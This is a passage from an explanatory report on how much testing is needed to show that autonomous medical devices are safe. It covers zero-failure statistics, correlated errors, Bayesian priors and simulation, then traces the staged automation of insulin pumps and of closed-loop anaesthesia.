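Different errors may need different limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that the owner of a workflow set a tolerable rate for each kind of critical error, and that software process documents automatically only if it meets every limit. It uses 2,995 cases as an example but warns against treating that as a universal sample size. With five kinds of error and a 5% risk of wrongly passing each one, the risk of wrongly passing at least one could reach 25%. Requiring 99% confidence for each would keep the total risk to at most 5%, but a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then require 4,603 cases without a critical error.

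The alternative to an absolute limit is non-inferiority, which means showing that the device is not worse than clinicians by more than a stated margin. If *p*D and *p*C are the dangerous-error rates of the device and the clinicians, and *M* is the margin, the developer tries to show that *p*D − *p*C is less than *M*. With separate groups of patients, the approximate number needed in each group is

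*n* = 6.18 × [*p*D(1 − *p*D) + *p*C(1 − *p*C)] ÷ *M*².

The factor 6.18 gives a 5% risk of passing a device that is worse than the clinicians by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one whose error rate matches the rate entered in the formula. If the device and the clinicians both make a dangerous error in 1 case in 1,000, and the margin is also 1 in 1,000, the trial needs about 12,350 patients in each group. An absolute test of whether the device's rate stays below 2 in 1,000, with the same chance of passing, needs about 9,700 patients in total. The comparison needs more patients because the clinicians' rate is also uncertain.

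Comparing the device with clinicians may still be worthwhile, because nobody may know how often clinicians make dangerous errors, and a fixed limit could be much stricter or laxer than ordinary care. But the margin needs a clinical justification, since in this example it would allow the device to make twice as many dangerous errors as the staff it replaces. Developers could also aim for fewer dangerous errors than clinicians make. For self-driving cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a typical target as several times safer than the average human driver.

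Comparing two upper bounds does not show that a device is non-inferior to clinicians. If the device has no dangerous errors in 3,000 cases and clinicians have none in 300, the 3/*n* rule gives upper bounds of 0.1% and 1%, and the device appears ten times safer only because it was tested on ten times as many cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments, and that the pessimism in each bound compounds when analysts combine several risks.

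### Decisions, hours or patients

The French norepinephrine pump made about 240 dosing decisions for a typical patient, so 13 patients would supply more than 2,995 decisions. If none were dangerous, a developer might claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Even if true, this would not be very reassuring, because at 1 dangerous error in 1,000 decisions, a patient has a 21% chance (1 − 0.999²⁴⁰) of receiving at least one dangerous dose over 240 decisions. *Scan the Skill* similarly warns that an AI agent with a failure rate of 0.5% per action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

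The claim would also be unsound because decisions about one patient are not independent. A drifting sensor can distort dozens of consecutive doses. Salako and Zhao explain that software failures often cluster because the inputs enter a region that the program handles badly and stay there for a while. For the pump, that region could be a patient with an unusual response to the drug, and a group of 13 patients might not include anyone like that.

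A common approximation converts correlated decisions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent decisions per patient = *m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

where *m* is the number of decisions per patient and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same patient. With 240 decisions and a correlation of only 0.05, each patient counts as about 18.5 independent decisions, and the developer needs 162 patients instead of 13. If the correlation is 1, each patient counts as a single decision and the developer needs 2,995. A trial without errors contains no information about how errors cluster, so the developer can't estimate *r* from it.

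It is usually safer to count patients, and to record a failure for any patient if the device made a dangerous error during treatment. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 patients then takes 2,995 patients and roughly 720,000 dosing decisions. Counting hours is useful when treatment lasts much longer for some patients than for others, but one patient's hours are correlated, just as the decisions are. For software that reads X-rays, counting patients is also better than counting films, because several films of the same chest may contain the same misleading shadow.

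Running the software repeatedly on one case adds even less. Qiu and colleagues had their model diagnose each patient five times and checked whether the answers agreed. This helped with conditions that resemble one another, where the model's answers were unstable. But when the record lacked a key scan result or the disease was atypical, the model could give the same wrong diagnosis every time.

Results from different patients can also be correlated. Patients in the same hospital share staff, sensors and local habits, so 3,000 patients from 20 hospitals are better evidence than 3,000 from one.

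### Rare groups and changing patients

If 2% of patients on norepinephrine had a rare heart condition, a trial of 2,995 patients would include about 60 of them. Even with no dangerous errors in those 60 cases, the true error rate in that group could be as high as 4.9%, or about 1 in 20. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in that group would take about 150,000 ordinary admissions, unless the developer specifically recruited such patients. If that is impractical, the entrance criteria can exclude them from automatic control.

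Some kinds of patient may not appear in the trial. A condition that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,995. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops upper bounds on how common a missing category could be. The bounds can help a team decide when to stop looking for new kinds of patient or failure, but they don't show how the device would treat a patient unlike any in the sample.

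Performance can differ greatly between groups. The model that Qiu and colleagues tested correctly diagnosed 84% of patients with one of seven common acute conditions, but only 48% of cases in a benchmark covering many specialties. Their protocol sent every case in that benchmark to a clinician.

The mix of patients may also change after the handover, for example if doctors come to trust a pump and start using it for sicker people. In the table below, the device's error rate within each patient group stays the same.

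| | Stable patients (1 dangerous error in 5,000) | Unstable patients (1 in 200) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial | 90% | 10% | 1 in 1,470 |
| After the handover | 70% | 30% | 1 in 610 |

A device that met a limit of 1 in 1,000 in the trial would now exceed it, and the hospital would learn this only by auditing cases after launch. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for generalising from a test to real use: the sample must be large enough, the test cases must represent those in real use, and good performance must extend beyond the particular cases tested. A larger sample can satisfy only the first condition.

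### Repeated looks and new software versions

The 5% risk of wrongly passing a device applies to a single analysis planned in advance. A developer who plans for 2,995 cases, observes one dangerous error and then extends the trial to 4,742 gives the device a second chance to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

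Restarting the count after every error is much worse. A device that makes a dangerous error in 1 case in 1,000 will eventually complete 2,995 cases in a row without one, on average after about 19,000 cases and 19 dangerous errors. A developer who reports only the final run would present it as proof that the error rate is lower than it is.

Trying several versions or settings of a device raises the same problem. Qiu and colleagues' protocol tests a single run first and, if that falls short, tests agreement across five runs, so a model has two chances to qualify. The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% risk among them. With two tests at 2.5% each, a developer would need 3,688 cases without a dangerous error to pass either one.

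Evidence collected before a software update may no longer count after it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that if a self-driving car had a fatal failure during testing, the redesign that followed could make the earlier data obsolete. A medical developer has the same problem after fixing a dangerous error. The fix may remove the fault, but it may also introduce a new one, and the earlier cases without a dangerous error came from software that the hospital will no longer use.

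By default, the count should start again whenever a change could affect the device's decisions. The developer of an X-ray reader can at least rerun it on all the old films in a few hours, apart from any used to design the fix, and examine every answer that changed. A pump can't repeat its old cases, because the patients' blood pressure responded to the doses that the previous version gave.

### Why testing cannot establish extremely low rates

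Aerospace engineers encountered these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system fails once in about 10 billion hours. A team testing one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if it tested 10,000 copies at once.

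Measuring how quickly the software improves as developers fix bugs may not avoid this problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and estimated that reaching the target would take 23 fixes, and that finding the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. The trend in human takeovers is no substitute, because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, treating takeovers as a measure of a car's safety gives companies an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of danger.

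*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In a talk, Strigini (2025) recalled Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had come to present a required failure rate of 1 in 1 billion per flight as a fact. Strigini added that formally writing out the argument for such a claim usually makes the claim more modest and shows what evidence is still missing.

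A clean test also becomes less informative as the harm becomes rarer. In Kaur's comparison, a system that causes harm in 1 in 1,000 cases would produce 520 clean results 59% of the time, and one that causes harm in 1 in 2,000 would do so 77% of the time, so the clean record hardly helps to tell them apart. Even a long record gives limited assurance about the future. If every possible error rate seemed equally likely at the start, a device with *n* clean cases has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) of getting through another *n* without an error, which is about one half whether *n* is 300 or 30,000.

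Most medical targets are far less strict than those in aviation. A limit of 1 dangerous error in 1,000 patients, each treated for about 28.5 hours, is about 1 in 28,500 hours of treatment. Treating the required 2,995 patients would take about 85,000 hours, or five weeks with 100 pumps running continuously. A limit of 1 in 1 million patients would require about 3 million cases without a dangerous error, more than almost any trial before launch could include.

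Butler and Finelli also describe an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in real use and a team can test each input in a tenth of a second, the billion-hour problem shrinks to 16 days of testing. Software that reads stored X-rays benefits because it can process years of films quickly, though the developer still has to establish the right answer for every film, which can be slow. A closed-loop device benefits much less, since nobody can speed up a real patient's response to a drug.

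### Adding earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the developer learned before the trial. A verified dose limiter, a silent trial and thousands of simulated patients all give some reason to expect the device to be safe. Analysts can include this evidence by using Bayesian statistics with a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate seemed before the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use all the information they have and be candid rather than conservative, because deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions.

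The difficulty is that after a clean trial, the result depends heavily on the prior. Few developers could justify a complete curve that assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use an approach called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few statements:

- an engineering goal *g*, an error rate well below the limit that the developer has to demonstrate;
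- the prior confidence *θ* that the device has met this goal;
- a floor, the lowest error rate that anyone could credibly claim for such a device.

Many priors agree with these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the device. If the trial is clean, that prior treats every good device as only just meeting the goal *g*, and every bad device as only just worse than the limit *b*. Bad devices of this kind are the ones most likely to get through a trial without an error. The confidence that the error rate is below *b* after *n* clean cases is then

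*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

In a medical example, the limit is 1 dangerous error in 1,000 cases, the goal is 1 in 10,000, and the prior confidence that the device meets the goal is 90%. The chance of completing 830 cases without a dangerous error is 92.0% for a device that just meets the goal and 43.6% for a device at the limit. Weighting these chances by the prior confidence gives 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044. After 830 clean cases, the confidence that the device meets the goal is therefore 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The trial needs 830 clean cases instead of 2,995, but this number depends heavily on the prior confidence.

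| Prior confidence that the device meets 1 in 10,000 | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The pattern is the same in Zhao and colleagues' main example, where they calculate how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10% confidence, 476 million are needed.

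The prior itself needs evidence, because a developer who is already 95% sure needs no trial at all, as the last row of the medical table shows. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved safe. For most medical devices that use machine learning, that history is short. If a team starts from 90% confidence when the evidence supports only 50%, it will report 95% confidence after 830 cases without a dangerous error, when those cases justify only 68%.

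The goal also limits what a trial can prove. With these inputs, no number of cases without a dangerous error would support a rate below 1 in 10,000, because the developer gave no reason to expect a lower one. With a floor of 1 in 1 million and 90% prior confidence, a single dangerous error raises the requirement from 830 cases to about 7,660, more than the 4,742 in the standard calculation. The method assumes the worst about what the error means, so it has an advantage over the standard calculation only if no dangerous errors occur.

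Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates and new locations. In the medical example, if the old version has 830 clean cases and the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further cases. If the developer is only 99% confident of this, it needs about 240 more clean cases, and at 80% confidence it needs about 2,190 more. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged pump to another hospital, but there the developer has to judge whether the patients and staff are similar enough.

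Correlated tests can weaken the argument further. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 5 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, that upper bound rises to 1 in 10. The calculation allows for the worst kind of clustering, in which 100,000 successes provide little more information than one.

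Under these assumptions, a very long clean record can reduce confidence, because it becomes more likely that the test cases were too easy or that the people checking the answers missed failures. A few failures can help by showing that the outcomes are not all dependent on one another. If the clean record depends on expert reviewers, planted errors can test the reviewers as they test supervisors.

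### What simulation can add

A developer can run 30,000 simulated patients in less time than it takes to recruit 30 real ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, point out that a simulation can also repeat an accident exactly and record every part of the system's response. Real trials contain surprises that no one thought to simulate, but they are harder to repeat, and their failures are harder to explain.

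Simulation is most useful for testing rare and dangerous situations. Kaur calculates that if a test fails 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, passing it once provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary cases without harm, assuming that unsafe systems cause harm in 1 in 1,000 cases and acceptable ones in 1 in 2,000. For the norepinephrine pump, such a test might combine a slowly drifting sensor with a sudden bleed. The developer would need some evidence for the two percentages, and a test that nearly all systems pass, or nearly all fail, would add almost no information.

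Simulated patients cannot replace real ones in the zero-failure table. After 30,000 clean runs, the developer knows that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 for patients who behave like the simulated ones. If 2% of real patients respond in ways the simulator does not reproduce, their error rate remains unknown, however many more simulations are run. In the worst case, the device would harm all of them, and the overall error rate would be 20 times a limit of 1 in 1,000.

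Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using several simulations with different levels of realism, as well as real trials. A developer can also test the simulator by having it predict how new patients will respond before their results are known. If the predictions are accurate, simulated runs without a dangerous error can justify entering a higher prior confidence into the conservative Bayesian calculation, which reduces the number of real patients needed. The developer should not then add the same runs to *n*, because that would count the evidence twice.

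## How did insulin pumps move towards full automatic control?

Insulin pumps have the longest record of control passing from user to device in stages. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so a pump delivers it under the skin, as a small continuous background dose and as larger doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Users once made all the dosing decisions, but since 2009 manufacturers have moved these decisions to the pump a few at a time.

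| Step | Example | What the user can stop doing | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension at low glucose | Medtronic Paradigm Veo | Stopping the pump during a low | Sets every dose |
| Predictive suspension | Tandem Basal-IQ | Stopping the pump before a low | Sets every dose |
| Automatic background insulin | Medtronic MiniMed 670G | Adjusting the background rate | Gives boluses for meals and high glucose |
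| Automatic corrections | Tandem Control-IQ | Correcting most high readings | Counts carbohydrates and gives meal boluses |
| Simplified meal entry | Beta Bionics iLet | Counting carbohydrates | Enters each meal as small, medium or large |
| Optional meal entry | Diabeloop DBLG2 | Entering every meal | Enters meals when tighter control is worth the effort |
| No meal entry | CamAPS Liberty | Entering meals at all | Looks after the equipment and answers alarms |

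Most trials measure time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also count severe lows, in which the patient needs someone else's help.

### Stopping insulin at night

The first commercial step was automatic suspension, according to the review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. If the sensor under the skin detected low glucose and the patient did not answer the alarm, the Veo pump stopped insulin for up to two hours. This was a sensible decision to automate first, because someone who is asleep or unconscious can't answer an alarm, and a mistaken suspension withholds at most two hours of background insulin. The review reports that glucose rose only mildly after these suspensions.

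*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) tested the feature for three months in 247 people prone to lows at night. Those with automatic suspension had 31.8% fewer night-time lows, and their long-term average glucose did not worsen. In the 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours and could be analysed, glucose averaged 169 mg/dL two hours after insulin resumed and was above 200 mg/dL in 26% of cases. Nobody developed ketoacidosis.

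All four people who had a severe low were in the group without suspension. If the feature made no difference, all four would still fall in that group about 7% of the time, so the trial is only weak evidence about severe lows. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to suspend at 70, the threshold for nearly all the suspensions in the trial, would have kept delivering insulin. The sensor's readings differed from blood measurements by 13.6% on average, so a true level of 70 could easily read as 60 or 80.

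Predictive suspension acts earlier. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the pump forecasts low glucose from the glucose trend and the insulin still active in the body. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more.

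### Virtual patients in place of animals

A pump that can only suspend insulin can't cause an overdose. Every later step lets the pump add insulin, and nobody can remove a dose once it is under the skin. Developers used to test such controllers on animals before people. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal tests.

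The simulator is a set of equations that describe how quickly a meal releases glucose into the blood, how quickly insulin reaches the blood from under the skin, and how strongly it lowers glucose. A virtual patient is one set of values for these equations, such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin. The original population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. During a test, the virtual patient eats, the equations give the next glucose level, and the program adds a realistic sensor error. The controller receives only this imperfect reading and calculates a dose, which goes back into the equations.

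The simulator replaced animal tests, but developers still had to run human trials. The University of Virginia developed both the simulator and the system from which Control-IQ descends, so the controller and the simulator could share a mistake, as they could in the automatic fluid system.

### Letting the pump add insulin

Researchers first automated insulin delivery overnight, when meals and exercise seldom disturb glucose. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* pooled studies of 40 adults and adolescents, who used automatic control at home without supervision on 87% of nights. The algorithm gave 17% more insulin overnight than their usual treatment did. Its autonomy covered only a narrow class of decisions made at night.

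Daytime control followed. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, a crossover trial, 29 adults with well-controlled diabetes had glucose levels in the target range 76.2% of the time with the closed loop and 65.6% with their usual pump. The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G in 2016. According to Fierce Biotech's *Closed-loop artificial pancreas from Tandem, Dexcom aces Type 1 diabetes study*, the 670G adjusts background insulin but gives no automatic boluses, and people called it the first "hybrid" closed loop because the user still doses for meals.

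Control-IQ added limited automatic corrections. If it predicts that glucose will exceed 180 mg/dL in half an hour, it can give a bolus of 60% of the dose calculated from the user's settings, at most once an hour. When the full correction would be two units, the pump gives 1.2 and waits for further readings before giving more.

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) compared Control-IQ with a pump and sensor that were not linked in this way, in 168 people over six months. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by 13 minutes a day. No one in either group had a severe low, but one person on Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis.

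The 112 people on Control-IQ supplied more than 5 million glucose readings, one every five minutes. None had a severe low, but with only 112 patients, the risk could still be as high as 2.6% every six months. Larger datasets support the gain in time in range. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found an improvement of 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 14.0), although time spent low during the day did not change significantly. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 users gained over 10 percentage points and maintained the gain all year. That analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it excluded anyone who stopped early.

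Trials also select people who can manage the equipment. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, only 86 of the 102 people who entered the practice period reached randomisation. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 62% of the Control-IQ users who reported their household income had at least $100,000 a year.

Severe lows occurred in very young children, whose parents supervise the pump. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial in 102 children aged two to six. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ and hardly changed with standard care. There were two severe lows among the 68 children on Control-IQ and one among the 34 on standard care, the same rate. One child on Control-IQ had ketoacidosis.

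### Taking authority back from the pump

When the six-month trial ended, 109 of the 112 Control-IQ users joined a follow-up experiment. Brown, Beck and Raghinaru (2020), in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 54 of them to stay on Control-IQ and 55 to switch to predictive suspension, which is less automated. Both groups kept the same model of pump and sensor, so they differed only in how much control the pump had over insulin delivery.

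Over the next 13 weeks, time in range was 67.6% with Control-IQ and 60.4% with predictive suspension, which was close to that group's level before the first trial. Time below 70 mg/dL was nearly identical, at 1.75% and 1.84%, and nobody in either group had a severe low. Letting the system add insulin therefore reduced high glucose without causing more lows, and suspension alone was enough to keep lows rare. Developers would want this kind of comparison at every level of automation to decide whether the next step is worth its risk, but nobody has run one for most devices.

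### What it costs to skip meal entries

Meals are the hardest disturbance for a pump to handle because glucose can rise faster than insulin acts. If the user announces a meal beforehand, the pump can deliver insulin before glucose rises. Otherwise, it has to detect the meal from sensor readings after the rise has begun, so the insulin comes late. A larger dose can't simply make up for the delay, because the extra insulin would still be acting after the meal had been absorbed.

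Users of the iLet still have to announce meals, but the process is simpler. According to FDA, which cleared the device in 2023, they enter a meal as small, medium or large instead of counting carbohydrates, and the algorithm needs only their body weight to start. Its main randomised trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, included 326 people and lasted 13 weeks. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the iLet than with standard care. There were 17.7 severe lows per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

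DBLG2, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for people aged 12 and over, makes meal entry optional. Most of the evidence comes from its manufacturer, Diabeloop. In a trial of 49 adolescents summarised by Diabeloop (2026), time in range was 5.89 percentage points lower when users announced no meals than when they announced all of them. That difference is 85 minutes a day, more than half of the improvement Control-IQ achieved over an ordinary pump. The company calls the result non-inferior, but that depends on how large a loss the trial's design allowed. Even without meal announcements, the adolescents' time in range was almost 14 points higher than on their usual treatment.

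Diabeloop also analysed 2,335 adults who used the previous version, DBLG1. Those who declared fewer than one meal a day on average spent 67% of the time in range, compared with 72.5% for those who declared three or more. Users chose how often to declare meals, so skipping entries may not have caused the 5.5-point gap. People who rarely declare meals may also eat less regularly or neglect their sensors, which would make skipping look worse than it is. Skipping could also look better than it is. Diabeloop reports that users who trusted the algorithm declared fewer meals, and they may have trusted it because it already worked well for them.

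The drop in time in range was smaller when days were compared rather than people. Among 1,212 adults, the median time in range was almost 70% on days with no meal announced, 3 percentage points below the median for all days. But people may skip announcements on days when they eat little, so this comparison may understate the drop. The randomised figure of about 6 points is the most trustworthy of the three, although it comes from only 49 adolescents. In all these studies, time in range fell mainly because people spent more time with high glucose, not because they had more lows. Diabeloop warns that results vary considerably between individuals.

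DBLG2 also keeps adjusting its settings to each user's history. Each user ends up with a slightly different dosing rule, so a trial of such a pump tests how it adapts.

### Pumps that need no meal entry

CamAPS Liberty received its CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, in January 2026 for people with type 1 diabetes. *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX*, an article from the diabetes news service Close Concerns, describes it as a mode within an existing phone app. In the app's standard mode, the algorithm adjusts background insulin every eight to 12 minutes and the user gives meal boluses. In the new mode, a more proactive version of the algorithm also covers meals. Close Concerns calls this the first available system that does not require users to announce meals, though Diabeloop had made announcements optional in some of its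 European software a year earlier.

In studies, Liberty controlled glucose better than a pump without automation, but average time in range was still below the usual goal of 70%, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*. Roman Hovorka of the University of Cambridge, speaking for the system, suggested it may be most useful to people with poor glucose control and those who want a break from managing their diabetes.

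Insulet, which makes the tubeless Omnipod pump, has started with type 2 diabetes in its move to fully automatic control. Many people with type 2 still make some insulin, so a late meal dose is probably less dangerous for them. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports a study of 24 people who gave no meal boluses and spent 68% of the time in range, "a 24% improvement" over injections. They started at 44% if that means percentage points, or at about 55% if it means a relative increase. Median time below range was 0.14%, and nobody had a severe low or ketoacidosis. Insulet tried several versions of the algorithm during the study, and the 68% applies to the final one. Even if all 24 people had used that version throughout, seeing no severe lows would be compatible with a risk of up to 12%.

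Insulet's larger randomised trial, EVOLVE, will enrol up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes at up to 40 US sites. In March 2026, the FDA gave permission to test the system, and Insulet plans to apply for clearance in 2027 and launch in 2028. RTTNews' *Insulet Presents Positive Pivotal Trial Data For Omnipod 6 And FLC* reports that the company has also presented another feasibility study, EVOLUTION 3. If all 350 people in EVOLVE used the pump and none had a severe low, a person's risk of one over the trial could still be almost 0.9%.

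MiniMed and Tandem are close behind Insulet. MiniMed, formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, has begun a pivotal trial of Vivera, an algorithm that detects unannounced meals and gives boluses for them. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first study in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, with three consecutive three-week phases. In feasibility testing, time in range was about 74% with no user input and 78% to 79% when users could still add boluses. Tandem is developing a system with the University of Virginia and, like Insulet, aims to apply to FDA in 2027. Bellini also reports that FDA has cleared twiist, another automated insulin system, for type 2 diabetes.

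Companies still define "fully closed loop" differently. Insulet's chief executive includes automating the initial settings, so that a clinician never has to choose or adjust them. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the charity Breakthrough T1D published a consensus framework in October for what such a system must achieve, whatever technology it uses. A large part of the remaining work concerns exercise, which can lower glucose quickly. Diabeloop names detecting exercise as its next research problem.

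### What the loop depends on

In March 2019, investigators in the Control-IQ trial found a software error that simulation and earlier testing had missed. It could stop insulin for several hours, or give an unwanted bolus when delivery restarted. The investigators suspended automatic control, and 33 people in the main trial went back to dosing by hand for a median of 14 days while they waited for an update. In the follow-up experiment, the suspension lasted about four weeks and affected 50 of the 54 people on Control-IQ. No serious adverse events occurred.

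Smaller failures are routine. Apart from that suspension, the main reason users lost automatic control in the follow-up was a broken connection between the sensor and the pump. Control-IQ was active for a median of 88% of the remaining time, so the typical user was without it for nearly three hours a day. In the group with predictive suspension, two people developed high glucose with ketones, an early sign of ketoacidosis, because the infusion set that carries insulin into the body had failed. A better algorithm can't fix that, because insulin may not reach the body even when the algorithm calculates the right dose.

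A faulty sensor is harder to notice. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read falsely low for long periods, and said it had received reports of seven deaths that might be connected. A pump that relied on such a sensor would withhold insulin from someone whose glucose was normal or high. Suspending insulin is the least risky decision to automate, but in this case it would cause the harm, and the main protection would be a limit on how long the suspension could last.

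The return to manual dosing in 2019 went smoothly partly because everyone in the trial had already used insulin for at least a year. They had their own settings and knew how to count carbohydrates. Someone who starts on a pump that needs neither may not know what to do when automatic control stops. Close Concerns asked what would return Liberty users to manual mode and which fallbacks the system has, neither of which the launch announcement had covered. As pumps require less input, manufacturers will have to rely more on a preset delivery rate that is safe without any decision from the user, and on training people in manual dosing, which they will seldom practise.

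### Why insulin is an easier case than most

A glucose sensor measures the quantity that the pump controls every five minutes, day and night. The pump can deliver part of a correction, and later readings show the effect. A manufacturer can also collect months of results from thousands of homes at little cost. Few other treatments can be monitored so inexpensively with a measurement so close to the outcome.

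Glucose also usually changes slowly enough for someone to act. The system can suspend insulin or sound an alarm many minutes before low glucose becomes dangerous, whereas a nurse has about five minutes in total to act when a norepinephrine line is blocked.

The most important safeguard is the patient, who is usually awake, trained and carrying sugar. Someone who feels shaky can eat it, and this works even if the sensor, the pump and the phone have all failed. This protection is weakest during sleep and in small children, which is also where severe lows are most frightening. A patient under anaesthesia does not have it.

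## How far has autonomy gone in anaesthesia, ventilation and surgery?

A patient under anaesthesia can't notice a wrong dose or call for help, and an error can do lasting harm within minutes. The same is true of many patients on ventilators, and a surgical robot can injure someone in less than a second. Clinicians therefore usually stay in the room, and most trials compare clinicians with and without an automatic device. These trials can show that the device controls the patient's condition well, but not that the clinician could safely leave.

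### Anaesthesia guided by brain waves

General anaesthesia usually combines a drug that keeps the patient unconscious, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. To control the first drug, a machine needs a measure of how deeply unconscious the patient is, usually the bispectral index (BIS). Software calculates the BIS from the brain's electrical activity, recorded through sensors on the forehead, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean deeper anaesthesia. Eichhorn (2026) explains in *Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia* that anaesthesia that is too deep can destabilise the circulation and may lead to confusion after surgery, while a patient whose anaesthesia is too light may move during the operation.

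*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a machine that controls all three drugs. While the patient is falling asleep, the machine records the BIS alongside the estimated concentration of propofol, the drug that causes unconsciousness. It fits an S-shaped curve to these values and uses it to find the concentration at which that patient's BIS should be 45. The pump then delivers propofol to reach that concentration, which the software recalculates during the operation.

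Pain is harder to automate, because no pain monitor is in wide use. The machine relies on the fact that remifentanil, the painkiller, reduces the amount of propofol a patient needs. If *x* is the concentration of remifentanil and *y* is the concentration of propofol that keeps the BIS at 45, the software fits the curve

*y* = *b* + *c*/(*x* − *a*),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers estimated for each patient. However much remifentanil the patient receives, *y* never falls below *b*. At the bend in the curve, where *x* = *a* + √*c*, the propofol requirement is still √*c* above that floor. The machine aims for the point where only 20% of this excess remains, which is *x* = *a* + 5√*c*. Beyond it, more remifentanil would hardly reduce the need for propofol, and the developers take this as a sign that pain relief is close to its maximum.

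The trial randomly assigned 120 surgical patients in Japan to the machine or to manual control. Pain control, depth of anaesthesia and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the operation with the machine and 65% with an anaesthetist adjusting the drugs. Pain control was almost perfect in both groups, so the difference came from the other two. No patient had a severe adverse event, but the automatic group had only 60 patients, so the true risk could still be as high as 5%.

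The software never lets the propofol target fall below 1.4 micrograms per millilitre in patients under 80, so that they don't wake during surgery. In one patient, this safety limit kept the drug flowing even though the BIS was often already too low.

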